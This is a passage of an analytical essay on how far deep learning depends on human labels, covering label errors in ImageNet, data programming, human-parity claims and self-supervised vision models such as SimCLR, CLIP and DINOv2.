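Labeling specifies what the task is, even though it leaves the network to find a way to do it. People often instruct each other in the same way. A manager who shows a new employee fifty letters, sorted into "urgent" and "can wait", has told him what she wants, even though she relies on him to work out the principle. If his principle conflicts with her judgment about a letter, her judgment decides where it belongs. Similarly, in ImageNet, people's judgment determines the correct answer for a new photograph, and the labels are samples of that judgment.

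### The dataset as source code

Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* makes a stronger claim for labels by treating the dataset as part of a program's source code. In his account, a programmer writing ordinary code picks a single point in the space of possible programs. With a neural network, people state a goal for the program's behavior and choose an architecture that defines a region of that space. Training then searches the region for a program that works.

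Karpathy extended the comparison to the tools the new programmers would need. He imagined a version of GitHub in which each revision adds or changes labels, and an editor that would use the loss on each example to find images that were probably mislabeled. These proposals make sense only if people deliberately change labels to change what a program does, which is good evidence that labeling can be a form of specification.

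The comparison is weaker for compiling. A compiled program does what its source code specifies, so a programmer can read the code and work out what will happen in a case she never tested. Nobody can read 1.28 million labels and work out what AlexNet will do with a new photograph. Karpathy acknowledges a similar problem when he lists the drawbacks, noting that networks can fail silently by adopting biases from their training data and that the datasets are often too large to examine properly.

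His notion of a goal is also very broad, because one of his two examples is winning a game of Go. If stating any goal counts as hand-specification, labels are no more hand-specified than any other stated goal. The words "case by case" in premise 3 avoid this problem, since people state the rules of Go only once. The labeling argument should therefore rest on the workers' repeated decisions, not merely on people having chosen a goal.

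### Labels written as rules

The contrast between rules and cases is less sharp when people write rules to produce the labels. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for tasks where hand-labeling would cost too much, such as finding sentences in scientific papers that report a gene causing a disease. Users write short programs called labeling functions. Each takes an example and returns "true", "false" or no answer. One function might look up the gene and the disease in an existing database, and another check for a telling phrase between their names.

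The functions make mistakes and contradict each other, so the method estimates how accurate each one is. It can do this without any correct answers, by comparing how often the functions agree. Suppose that two functions have accuracies *a* and *b* and make their errors independently. When both give an answer, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

because they are either both right or both wrong. Suppose the first function agrees with each of two others 74 percent of the time, and those two agree with each other 68 percent of the time. If all three are right more often than not, the only accuracies that fit are 90, 80 and 80 percent.

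Suppose the first function returns "true" for a sentence and the other two return "false". If "true" and "false" are equally common, the relative weight of "true" is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036 and that of "false" is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The probability of "true" is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36, which training uses as its target. Earlier systems put the functions in a fixed order and took the first answer, which here would have been "true". Those systems often needed weeks or more of expert tuning.

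A few functions produced very large training sets:

| Task | Labeling functions | Labeled examples | Examples per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in news articles | 40 | 2.03 million | 51,000 |
| Gene mutations and their effects | 146 | 256,000 | 1,750 |
| Interactions between genes | 7 | 129,000 | 18,400 |
| Mentions of diseases | 12 | 418,000 | 34,800 |

For the last task, a handful of bioinformatics researchers spent less than eight hours writing functions, with no labeled training set. The resulting model's F1 score came within 10 points of the score of a model trained on hand labels. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's findings that are correct with the share of all correct findings that it makes.

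Here hand-specification has moved into the labels. The functions contain experts' explicit beliefs about how scientists describe genes and diseases, the sort of knowledge Sutton advises against building in. The reply that labels contain no theories therefore fails here, as it does for the speech networks of 2012, whose frame labels came partly from a hand-built recognizer.

Ratner and colleagues note that a hand label is a special case of a labeling function, one that covers a single example. On this view, hand labels and written rules differ in how many examples each one covers. That is a good argument for premise 3, since almost everyone would agree that writing labeling functions is specifying by hand. But it leaves out Polanyi's point, because an expert who writes a function has to state a reason for her answer, while a worker can recognize a cat without stating one.

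Rules also did not completely replace case-by-case judgment. Ratner and colleagues still used hand-labeled examples to evaluate the finished models on three of the tasks.

### Labels from instruments and from other models

Sometimes no person decides the individual labels. To train a network to estimate distances from photographs, engineers can mount a laser rangefinder next to the camera and use its readings as labels. People chose to measure distance and designed the instrument, but its readings don't depend on anyone's opinion of the scene. It can also label new scenes without new human judgments. Premise 3 does not apply to such labels, even though a network learns from them in the same way as it does from human labels.

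Vision researchers disagreed in 2026 about whether 3D representations are hand-crafted. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT had argued in a blog post that computer vision in its present form would soon disappear. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes his complaint that researchers still tune models for tasks such as 3D reconstruction. In his view, newer models that learn to predict how a scene will change can skip such intermediate steps. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a laboratory at Brown University, disputes his description of 3D as a hand-crafted representation of the sort the bitter lesson warns against. According to the reply, an object's shape is a physical property that people can measure, unlike a grammar, which linguists devised. Doctors treat the three-dimensional images from CT and MRI scanners as raw data.

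The reply's distinction between a physical quantity and its digital representation resolves much of the dispute. The distance to a wall is not hand-crafted, but people choose whether to store the room as a cloud of points or a mesh of triangles. They also choose whether to make a model produce 3D at all, and this seems to be the choice Sitzmann objects to. Measurement involves some design too. The reply's own examples are CT images, which a computer has to reconstruct from X-ray projections, and ordinary digital photographs, which involve reconstruction from the camera's sensor readings.

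*The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* adds that measured 3D data may reduce how many examples models need. It cites 3D generation models trained on fewer than a million objects, compared with billions of pictures for image generators. The two kinds of model do different jobs, so the comparison is weak evidence, and the reply acknowledges that the effect still needs to be quantified. If the effect holds up, knowing what to measure would be valuable human knowledge that engineers supply once instead of for every example.

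The human content of labels from another model depends on how that model learned. Rogers argues that models trained on text written by a language model still depend on human knowledge, since the first model relied on the same knowledge. The same is true of pictures. Suppose people label 100,000 photographs, and a network trained on them labels ten million more. The new set is a hundred times as large, but the human labels behind it still contain at most about a million bits. Rogers's conclusion doesn't hold for every model. A Go program that learned only from games against itself could label millions of positions with the move it would play. A second network could learn from those labels by ordinary supervised learning, and the only human specification behind them would be the rules of the game and the design of the programs.

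## Label errors and networks that outdo their labels

The mistakes people make when labeling offer a way to test premises 2 and 3 together. If the labels are the standard, a network loses a point whenever it correctly names an object that someone mislabeled. If a network only copies human judgments, it should never be more accurate than those judgments. Researchers have spent years looking for labeling mistakes in ImageNet, mostly in its validation set, 50,000 photographs with public labels that they use in place of the competition's secret test set.

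### One picture, several acceptable labels

The early checks that found few errors in ImageNet used the same kind of yes-or-no question as the original labeling. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, studied what this question misses. For each of 10,000 validation photographs, they collected about 14 possible labels from ten networks and the original dataset. Some workers judged each label on its own, as ImageNet's workers had. Others saw the most plausible labels together, chose one for each object and identified the main object.

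Workers who judged labels in isolation accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 percent of the photographs. Even when a picture seemed to show a single object, they often accepted several classes that could not all be right. Someone who is shown a small terrier and asked "Is this a Norfolk terrier?" may well say yes if she doesn't know that ImageNet has 23 other kinds of terrier. Workers who saw the alternatives together accepted far fewer labels.

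Workers answering the yes-or-no question therefore had little chance to correct a search engine that returned the wrong breed. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that the search engines may have determined the contents of some classes more than the workers did. This weakens premise 3, because software and whoever captioned the pictures online partly specified those classes.

More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these 2,156 pictures, most workers thought the main object was something other than the official label. For example, a picture of a soldier might be labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, although "military uniform" is also a class and the uniform takes up more of the picture. Networks scored about ten percentage points lower on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared when any of the objects counted as a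 correct answer.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabeled the whole validation set. Six networks proposed labels, and the team kept the original label if all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 pictures, five people judged up to eight candidates at a time. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the remaining 3,163 had no acceptable label. Some of the labeling problems came from the list of classes, which includes both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", a pair that even careful labelers can't tell apart.

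### How many labels are wrong

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used networks to find suspicious ones in ten datasets. Their method flags an example when the network gives its label a much lower probability than some other class. Five workers then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample of them in the largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Six of the datasets gave these results:

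| Dataset | Contents | Examples checked | Labels found wrong | Estimated error rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54 |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12 |

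The average over all ten datasets was 3.3 percent. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the examples the networks had not flagged. Some wrong labels had no obvious replacement. For ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the network's suggestion in 1,428 cases. A majority saw both the labeled object and the suggested one in 597 cases and neither in 293, and there was no majority in the other 598.

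A full check in 2026 found about twice as many errors in ImageNet. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to draw a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately and choose its class, with suggestions from several models. They judged about 12 percent of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of pictures that show nothing from any of the thousand classes. A third of the pictures had several valid labels. One snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to a non-expert. The team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which the original workers could hardly have done for millions of pictures.

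The new labels are also open to dispute. None of the seven annotators was a wildlife expert, and they were still checking their work when the paper came out. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the 2020 and 2026 relabelings and found that they agreed for only 86 percent of the pictures on whether the original label was right. By Guo's count, the original error rate is 15.7 percent according to the 2020 relabeling and 11.1 percent according to the 2026 one.

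Guo also looked at the 1,892 validation pictures that 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels all got wrong. According to the 2026 relabeling, 61 percent of these had a wrong label, excluding a few unclear cases. Researchers sometimes build harder tests by keeping the pictures that existing networks fail on, but this method also collects mislabeled pictures. In ImageNet-Hard, one such test, 32 percent of the pictures taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

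### A second test set

People's choices can affect the score even when the labels are correct. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They used pictures from the same period on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and gave workers nearly the same instructions. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, and the best network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

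The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking barely changed. If the drop had come from years of tuning networks to the old validation pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues suspected the way they had chosen the new pictures, so they tried three rules for choosing them. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its acceptance rate was the share who said that it showed the named object.

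| Rule for choosing pictures | Average acceptance rate (percent) | Average change in networks' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the acceptance rates of the old pictures | 73 | −11.8 |
| Require at least 70 percent | 85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten most accepted pictures per class | 93 | +2.1 |

The researchers had reviewed all three sets and removed wrong labels, yet accuracy differed by about 14 points between them. People decided how much agreement to require before accepting a picture, and that decision strongly affected the score but cannot be seen in any individual label.

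*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the first rule failed to make the new pictures as easy as the old ones, because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a picture. Suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90 percent of people would accept it, or doubtful, meaning 50 percent would. Suppose also that clear pictures make up 80 percent of the old set, which workers had already filtered, but only 20 percent of the new candidates.

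Now suppose eight of ten workers accept one picture from each group. The chance of exactly eight acceptances is 0.19 for a clear picture and 0.04 for a doubtful one. Given how common each kind is in each group, the old picture has a 95 percent chance of being clear, but the new one has only a 52 percent chance. Although both scored eight out of ten, the expected acceptance rate among people in general is 88 percent for the old picture and 71 percent for the new one. Matching the scores therefore gives the new set a larger share of doubtful pictures.

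Engstrom and colleagues showed each of the real pictures to 40 workers and measured average acceptance rates of 85.2 percent for the old set and 80.7 percent for the new one. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Pictures with several objects may account for some of that remainder. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports several valid labels for about 48 percent of the new pictures and 16 percent of the old ones, though an earlier check of 1,000 pictures had found a much smaller difference, 34.4 percent against 30.0 percent.

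The result of 2012 still stands. On the new pictures, AlexNet's top-answer accuracy fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and that of a system using Fisher vectors, the kind of hand-built features AlexNet had beaten, fell from 35.1 to 24.1 percent. Recht and colleagues could not fully reproduce the best Fisher vector system, so the exact gap means little, but AlexNet still did better. Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the label errors they had identified did not change the ranking of networks on ImageNet.

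### Networks that are right when the label is wrong

A small difference between networks is harder to trust, especially near the top of the scale. Beyer and colleagues scored ImageNet's original labels as if they were a network's predictions, and the original labels matched the new ones on 90.02 percent of the pictures. AlexNet reached 62.88 percent, but two networks from 2019, BiT-L and Noisy Student, reached 90.54 and 90.55 percent. Those two predicted people's considered judgments slightly better than the original labels did.

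The margin is only half a point, and both networks had also been trained on pictures outside ImageNet. BiT-L was one of the six networks that proposed candidates for the new labels, which may have raised its score. Still, a network that only reproduced ImageNet's labels could not have scored above 90.02.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined such disagreements one by one. They tested a network with three billion weights on 20,000 validation pictures for which earlier experts had listed all the acceptable labels they could find. The network still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five people reviewed each one and debated the new answers they disagreed on. For one picture of a plain yellow car, the network had answered "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that taxis there looked just like the car.

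The panel struck out 298 of the 676 mistakes because the network was right, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3 to 97.9 percent. About 40 percent of the remaining 378 were errors that hardly any person would make, such as labeling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Annotators have also changed their labels after seeing a model's answer. Volkov and colleagues describe an experiment from *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) in which trained annotators reconsidered difficult pictures for which the language model GPT-4o had given a different answer. In about half the cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

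These cases show that premise 2 is too strong if it means that the labels were the final standard of what was correct. But researchers also used human judgment to correct the labels, with more alternatives to compare, more time and sometimes an image search. Human judgment was the standard, and the labels were a quick record of it that people could correct by looking again. This fits the labeling argument's conclusion better than it fits premise 2.

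### How a network averages out mistakes

It may seem strange that a network can learn the right answer from wrong labels. Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of huskies, 80 with the label "husky" and 20 with the label "malamute". The labelers slipped at random, so nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups. The network therefore has to give all of them about the same probability *p* of being a husky, and its average loss on them is

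−0.8 ln(*p*) − 0.2 ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.50 when *p* is 0.8, and 0.64 when *p* is 0.95. The minimum is at 0.8, the share of correct labels. Since 0.8 is more than half, the network's top answer is the correct one, "husky", for all 100 pictures, although only 80 percent of their labels were correct.

Networks can tolerate even more label errors when there are more classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly across the nine wrong ones, the right label is still the most common as long as fewer than 90 percent of labels are wrong. At 90 percent, each class gets 10 percent of the labels. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, if the error rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes, which is 90 percent for ten.

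Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested a case close to this limit. For each correctly labeled digit from MNIST, they added 100 examples with random labels, and their network still got more than 90 percent of the test digits right. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, then for every 101 sevens, 11 have the label "7" and 10 have each of the other labels. A lead of one example could easily be due to chance, but with 101,000 sevens the lead grows to 1,000, far more than chance would produce. Rolnick and colleagues also found that the network needed considerably more data as the noise increased.

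The averaging works only while the network treats similar pictures alike. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels showed that a large network can memorize each label separately, including the wrong ones. Beyer and colleagues saw signs of this on ImageNet. When they trained one network ten times as long as usual, its accuracy on the new labels fell from 82.5 to 81.6 percent. They then used BiT-L to find suspicious training labels and removed about a tenth of the pictures. On the cleaned set, longer training raised accuracy from 82.8 to 83.3 percent.

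Premise 3 is consistent with all of this, since it already requires the labels to follow a shared pattern. A single label in such a dataset is weak evidence about the right answer. But a network that is more accurate than its labels does more than copy them, so people specify less of its behavior than the phrase "case by case" suggests.

### Mistakes that networks learn

Now suppose the 20 wrong labels all belong to huskies photographed in snow, because the labelers thought that dogs in snow were malamutes. The network can see the snow, so it can lower its loss by answering "malamute" for those pictures and "husky" for the rest. If the people who labeled the test set had the same habit, the results look like this:

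| | Random mistakes | Mistakes about dogs in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Network's answers that are correct | 100% | 80% |
| Network's score on the test labels | 80% | 100% |

When most labelers make the same mistake, a network that avoids it scores worse than one that repeats it, and collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help. Volkov and colleagues point out that with crowd workers in general, a majority vote reduces random errors but leaves shared biases in place.

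ImageNet contains mistakes of this sort. Of the pictures with the official label "desktop computer", 87 percent also show a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard. Beyer and colleagues calculated that someone who named one of the valid objects in each picture at random would match the official label only 29.9 percent of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71.1 percent of the time. They had evidently learned which kinds of picture came from a search for "desktop computer", which raises a network's score without making it better at recognizing computers.

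Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabeled test pictures, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the networks' overall ranking, but the researchers calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabeled pictures rose by 6 percent.

The relabeling by Volkov and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often a network repeats label errors. EVA-02, the most accurate network they tested, matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 pictures that show at least one of the classes. It gave a correct answer on about 42,570 of the pictures whose original label was right. Even if all of those answers matched the original label, the other 1,370 or so matches must come from the 4,150 pictures whose label was wrong. EVA-02 therefore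 repeated the wrong label on at least about a third of those pictures, and it gave a right answer about as often. Some of these errors confuse similar animals, and a network might make them even if it had learned from correct labels.

EVA-02's accuracy rose by only 0.05 points when Volkov and colleagues scored it with the new labels. GPT-5.4, a general model that depends less on this kind of training, gained 5.1 points, from 72.54 to 77.64 percent. Scoring with the original labels had apparently favored networks that had learned those labels' peculiarities.

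A whole category can also be a mistake, even if workers apply its definition faithfully. The full ImageNet dataset had 2,832 categories for people, taken from WordNet. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) concluded that at most 158 of them should remain, based on whether each was safe to use and how easily people could picture it. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is a philanthropist, for example, and a vote among workers would only record their prejudices about how philanthropists look. The competition's thousand classes included three of the categories for people (bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver), and the revision did not change them.

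### Human error on ImageNet

Claims that networks have surpassed people at recognizing objects usually rely on a human error rate of 5.1 percent. The figure comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who studied the classes and then labeled 1,500 test pictures, with five guesses for each. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the same pictures. *Where have we been?*, the slides by Li and Deng, lists the typical causes of human error as fine distinctions between classes, too little practice and not knowing that a class existed. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered by filters.

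*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* reports that a second person labeled 258 of the pictures with an error rate of 12.0 percent. GoogLeNet mislabeled 15 of the same pictures, or 5.8 percent. The first trained person did slightly better than GoogLeNet, while the second had about twice its error rate. The winning network of 2017 had a lower error rate than either person, at 2.25 percent, but two people are too few to represent human ability.

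These error rates also measure disagreement with the official labels. A dog breeder who posted a picture online under the correct name may have known the breed better than Karpathy, and image search results brought that name into the labels. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues gave the original labels an extra vote on animals. A network that beats Karpathy at naming terriers may do so because it learned from labels that reflect such people's knowledge.

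### Human parity in speech

Microsoft researchers claimed in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system had equaled people at transcribing telephone conversations. To measure human performance, they used a commercial service in which one professional transcribes a recording and the result is checked in a second pass. The professionals' transcripts differed from the official ones by 5.9 percent of words on Switchboard's test calls between strangers, and by 11.3 percent on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

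The transcribers heard the same short segments as the recognizer, from one side of the conversation only, and did not discuss difficult passages with each other. Microsoft's researchers described the result as the error rate of a trained professional working to industry standards. More careful transcribers might do better, so a recognizer that equals hurried transcribers could still be less accurate than careful ones.

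IBM's researchers doubted the figures and had the calls transcribed again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that parity with humans was attainable on Switchboard but "not achieved yet", and that it was still far off on CallHome. The dispute was partly about which people's accuracy should count as the standard.

Most of the recognizers' training data came from quick transcripts, so some of the typists' random errors could have averaged out, as mislabeled huskies do. But averaging could not make up for kinds of speech that were missing from the recordings. Nearly all the transcribed calls were between strangers, and IBM's researchers thought this was one reason recognizers did so much worse when people talked to their families.

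## How far vision and speech can be learned without human labels

Transcribing speech costs much more than recording it. If a speech recognizer could learn mostly from recordings, a shortage of transcribed family calls would matter much less. Premise 4 of the labeling argument is that the successes of deep learning needed human labels, and researchers have since tested how much a network can learn without them.

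Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten concerns about deep learning, the first being that it was data hungry. Marcus made up the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. He wrote that a person who hears this definition can use it immediately, whereas deep learning worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton's worry that the labeled training set might have to grow exponentially to cover changes in viewpoint, because convolution lets a network recognize an object anywhere in the frame but not from a new angle. Marcus's criticism applied to both the number of examples and the number of labels, which later research treated separately.

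### Four jobs for a label

Human labels can do four jobs:

1. Train the features. The labels correct the weights in every layer, so they determine what the network learns to detect.
2. Fit the read-out. A small classifier at the end turns the features into class names or letters, and it needs some examples of which is which.
3. Select the training data. People's judgments decide which pictures or recordings the network sees, even if it never sees the judgments themselves.
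4. Measure the result. Researchers compare the network's answers with human answers, and keep the designs that do best.

AlexNet relied on human judgments for all four jobs. A later system might need no labels for one job but still depend on them for another, so premise 4 has to be assessed separately for each.

### Training on two views of one picture

Self-supervised learning computes its training targets from the raw data. *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer* (2026), a paper on plant images, divides the methods for vision into two families. One hides part of a picture and trains the network to predict the missing part. The other, which includes contrastive learning and self-distillation, trains the network to give consistent outputs for different views of the same picture.

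SimCLR, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, is a well-known example of contrastive learning. It works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of photographs and makes two views of each by cropping it at random, sometimes mirroring it and changing its colors.
2. The network turns each view into a list of numbers.
3. For each view, the program measures how similar its list is to the lists for all the other views, on a scale from −1 to 1.
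4. The network has to pick out the view that came from the same photograph. The loss is low if that view is much more similar than the rest.

If *s*₊ is the similarity to the matching view and *s*_j the similarity to each candidate, including the match, the loss is

−ln( exp(*s*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*s*_j/τ) ),

where τ is a fixed number that controls how much small differences count. Suppose τ is 0.5, the matching view has a similarity of 0.8, and two views of other photographs have 0.3 and 0.1. The probability of the right match is 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.1 and 0, the loss falls to 0.31. This is the same calculation as for a photograph with the label "cat", except that each photograph is its own class and the program knows the answer because it made the views.

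Self-distillation uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of one photograph, and it doesn't compare that photograph with others. Each copy divides a total probability of 1 among thousands of unnamed categories. The student's loss is −Σ *p*_t ln *p*_s, where *p*_t and *p*_s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. With three categories, a teacher's output of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a student's output of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.89. Training reduces this loss by adjusting only the student's weights. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the teacher changes slowly and gives steadier targets.

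This method's loss is zero if both copies put every photograph in the same category with complete confidence, even though the network has learned nothing. Designers prevent this by adjusting the teacher's outputs so that a batch of photographs spreads over many categories. Because a low loss doesn't prove that the features are good, researchers need another way to check whether training has worked.

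### A billion random photographs

Before 2021, most of this research used ImageNet's photographs without their labels. Goyal, Caron and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* that people had already selected those photographs. The earlier results therefore showed only that a network could do without labels if it trained on selected pictures.

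Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a network called SEER on a billion random public Instagram images, without filtering them or removing duplicates. SEER sorts views of the images into 16,000 clusters and learns to predict the cluster of one view from another view of the same image. The team then fine-tuned it on ImageNet, continuing to train all its weights with labels. With all 1.28 million labels, SEER's top answer was right for 84.2 percent of the validation pictures.

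Fine-tuning lets the labels change the features too, so this figure doesn't show how much SEER had learned without labels. Tests with fewer labels are more informative. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training before the labels | 1% of labels (about 13 per class) | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 54.5 |
| A billion random images (SEER, same architecture) | 57.5 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet's own images, without labels (SimCLR v2) | 74.9 | 80.1 |

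Training on random photographs replaced most of the labels. With 1 percent of the labels, a larger version of SEER reached 60.5 percent accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 56.5 percent with all of them. But SimCLR v2 did much better with about 1.2 million ImageNet images than SEER did with a billion random ones. The two systems have different architectures and training methods, but SimCLR v2 also had an advantage from training on the kind of picture in the test, which it owed to the people who had voted on ImageNet's pictures.

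Even random Instagram pictures are not a random sample of what there is to see. *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (2022), a follow-up on SEER, found that the images naturally covered a wide range of places and people, but someone still chose to take and post each one. Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that this choice is a form of human supervision. For example, an object is in the center of a picture because a photographer put it there. He observes that an image search for "tiger" mostly returns tigers in standard poses, and that most of the cups in a search for "cup" have their handles on the right.

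Lao is right that photographers influence what a network learns. A photographer who centers a cat makes two random crops more likely to show the same animal. But "supervision" is a strong word for this influence, because she doesn't state what a program should answer. Her choice is therefore not hand-specification as the labeling argument defines it.

### Captions instead of classes

Captions are much closer to labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a system called CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text that they collected from the internet. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. CLIP is trained to identify which text belongs to which image in batches of 32,768 pairs, using the same kind of loss as in contrastive learning. The team first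 tried predicting the words of each caption. Matching whole captions to images was about twelve times as efficient, measured by how fast the system learned to recognize ImageNet's classes.

CLIP can classify images without a classifier trained on labeled examples. It puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a husky" and picks the sentence whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. This method was 76.2 percent accurate on ImageNet, matching ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on all 1.28 million labels. Radford and colleagues found that it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on CLIP's features with 16 labeled examples per class, or 16,000 in all.

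"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" suggests that a class name can do better than a few examples because it communicates the concept directly. A single photograph of a husky on a sofa could be an example of a dog, a sofa or a living room. Names can be ambiguous too, since ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Putting each name into 80 different sentences and averaging the results raised ImageNet accuracy by almost five points. The people who wrote those sentences were specifying the task by hand, but they did it once for the whole test rather than for each picture.

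People contributed more to CLIP's features than to AlexNet's. Picking one caption out of 32,768 equally likely ones takes 15 bits, so 400 million captions supply up to six billion bits in a single pass. That is over 450 times the upper limit for the ImageNet competition's labels. The team also influenced which image-caption pairs were collected by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries. These were mostly common words and article titles from Wikipedia, plus all the WordNet synsets not already on the list.

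CLIP therefore counts against premise 4 only if "labels" means answers that people gave for the purpose of training. People wrote the captions to describe pictures to other people, which makes this weak supervision. But they looked at individual pictures and said what was in them, as a paid labeler does. CLIP was also weak at tasks that captions seldom cover, such as counting objects, reading German traffic signs and finding tumors in tissue samples.

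### Photographs that resemble ImageNet

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) used no captions in *DINOv2*. They trained a network on 142 million images by self-distillation, hiding some patches of each image from the student network. To choose the images, they started with 1.2 billion from the web and several curated datasets, including ImageNet. An earlier self-supervised network turned every image into a list of numbers, and for each image in the larger curated datasets, the program typically retrieved the four web images with the most similar lists.

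After training, the team left the features unchanged and used ImageNet's labels only to fit a linear read-out, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. DINOv2's accuracy was 86.5 percent, slightly above the 86.2 percent of OpenCLIP, a large network trained on two billion captioned images. Accuracy was almost as high, at 83.5 percent, when the program skipped the read-out and classified each picture by a vote among the labels of the most similar photographs. Pictures of the same class evidently had similar features before any class labels were used.

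The selection of images helped, though less than one might expect. Oquab and colleagues trained the same network for the same time on 142 million images drawn at random from the web collection:

| Test | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Plant and animal species (iNaturalist 2018) | 68.0 | 82.3 |
| Kinds of place (Places205) | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| Outlining objects (ADE20K) | 48.5 | 47.7 |

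The first three rows give accuracy in percent, and the last measures how well the network's outlines overlap with the correct ones. Selection helped a lot with species, which ImageNet covers in detail, but made little difference for places and made outlines slightly worse. People's judgments about ImageNet's pictures thus influenced DINOv2 through the choice of images, but a network trained without this selection still scored 83.3 percent.

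Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) use ImageNet more directly in *DINOv3*. They started with 17 billion Instagram images, clustered them by their DINOv2 features, and sampled evenly across the clusters, which left 1.689 billion. They then added images similar to those in selected datasets, and some of the datasets themselves. On average, one training batch in ten contained only pictures from the ImageNet competition. Over a million batches of 4,096 images, the network would have processed each of those 1.28 million pictures about 320 times, and a typical Instagram picture about twice.

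In a shorter experiment with the same recipe, raw Instagram images gave an accuracy of 84.8 percent on ImageNet and the full mixture gave 87.2. The finished network has 6.7 billion weights, and labels fitted only the roughly four million in its read-out. Siméoni and colleagues compared it with several others, with these results in percent:

| Network | Source of the features | ImageNet | ImageNet, relabeled |
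|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | class labels | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| PEcore | captions | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 87.3 | 89.9 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 85.9 | 88.6 |

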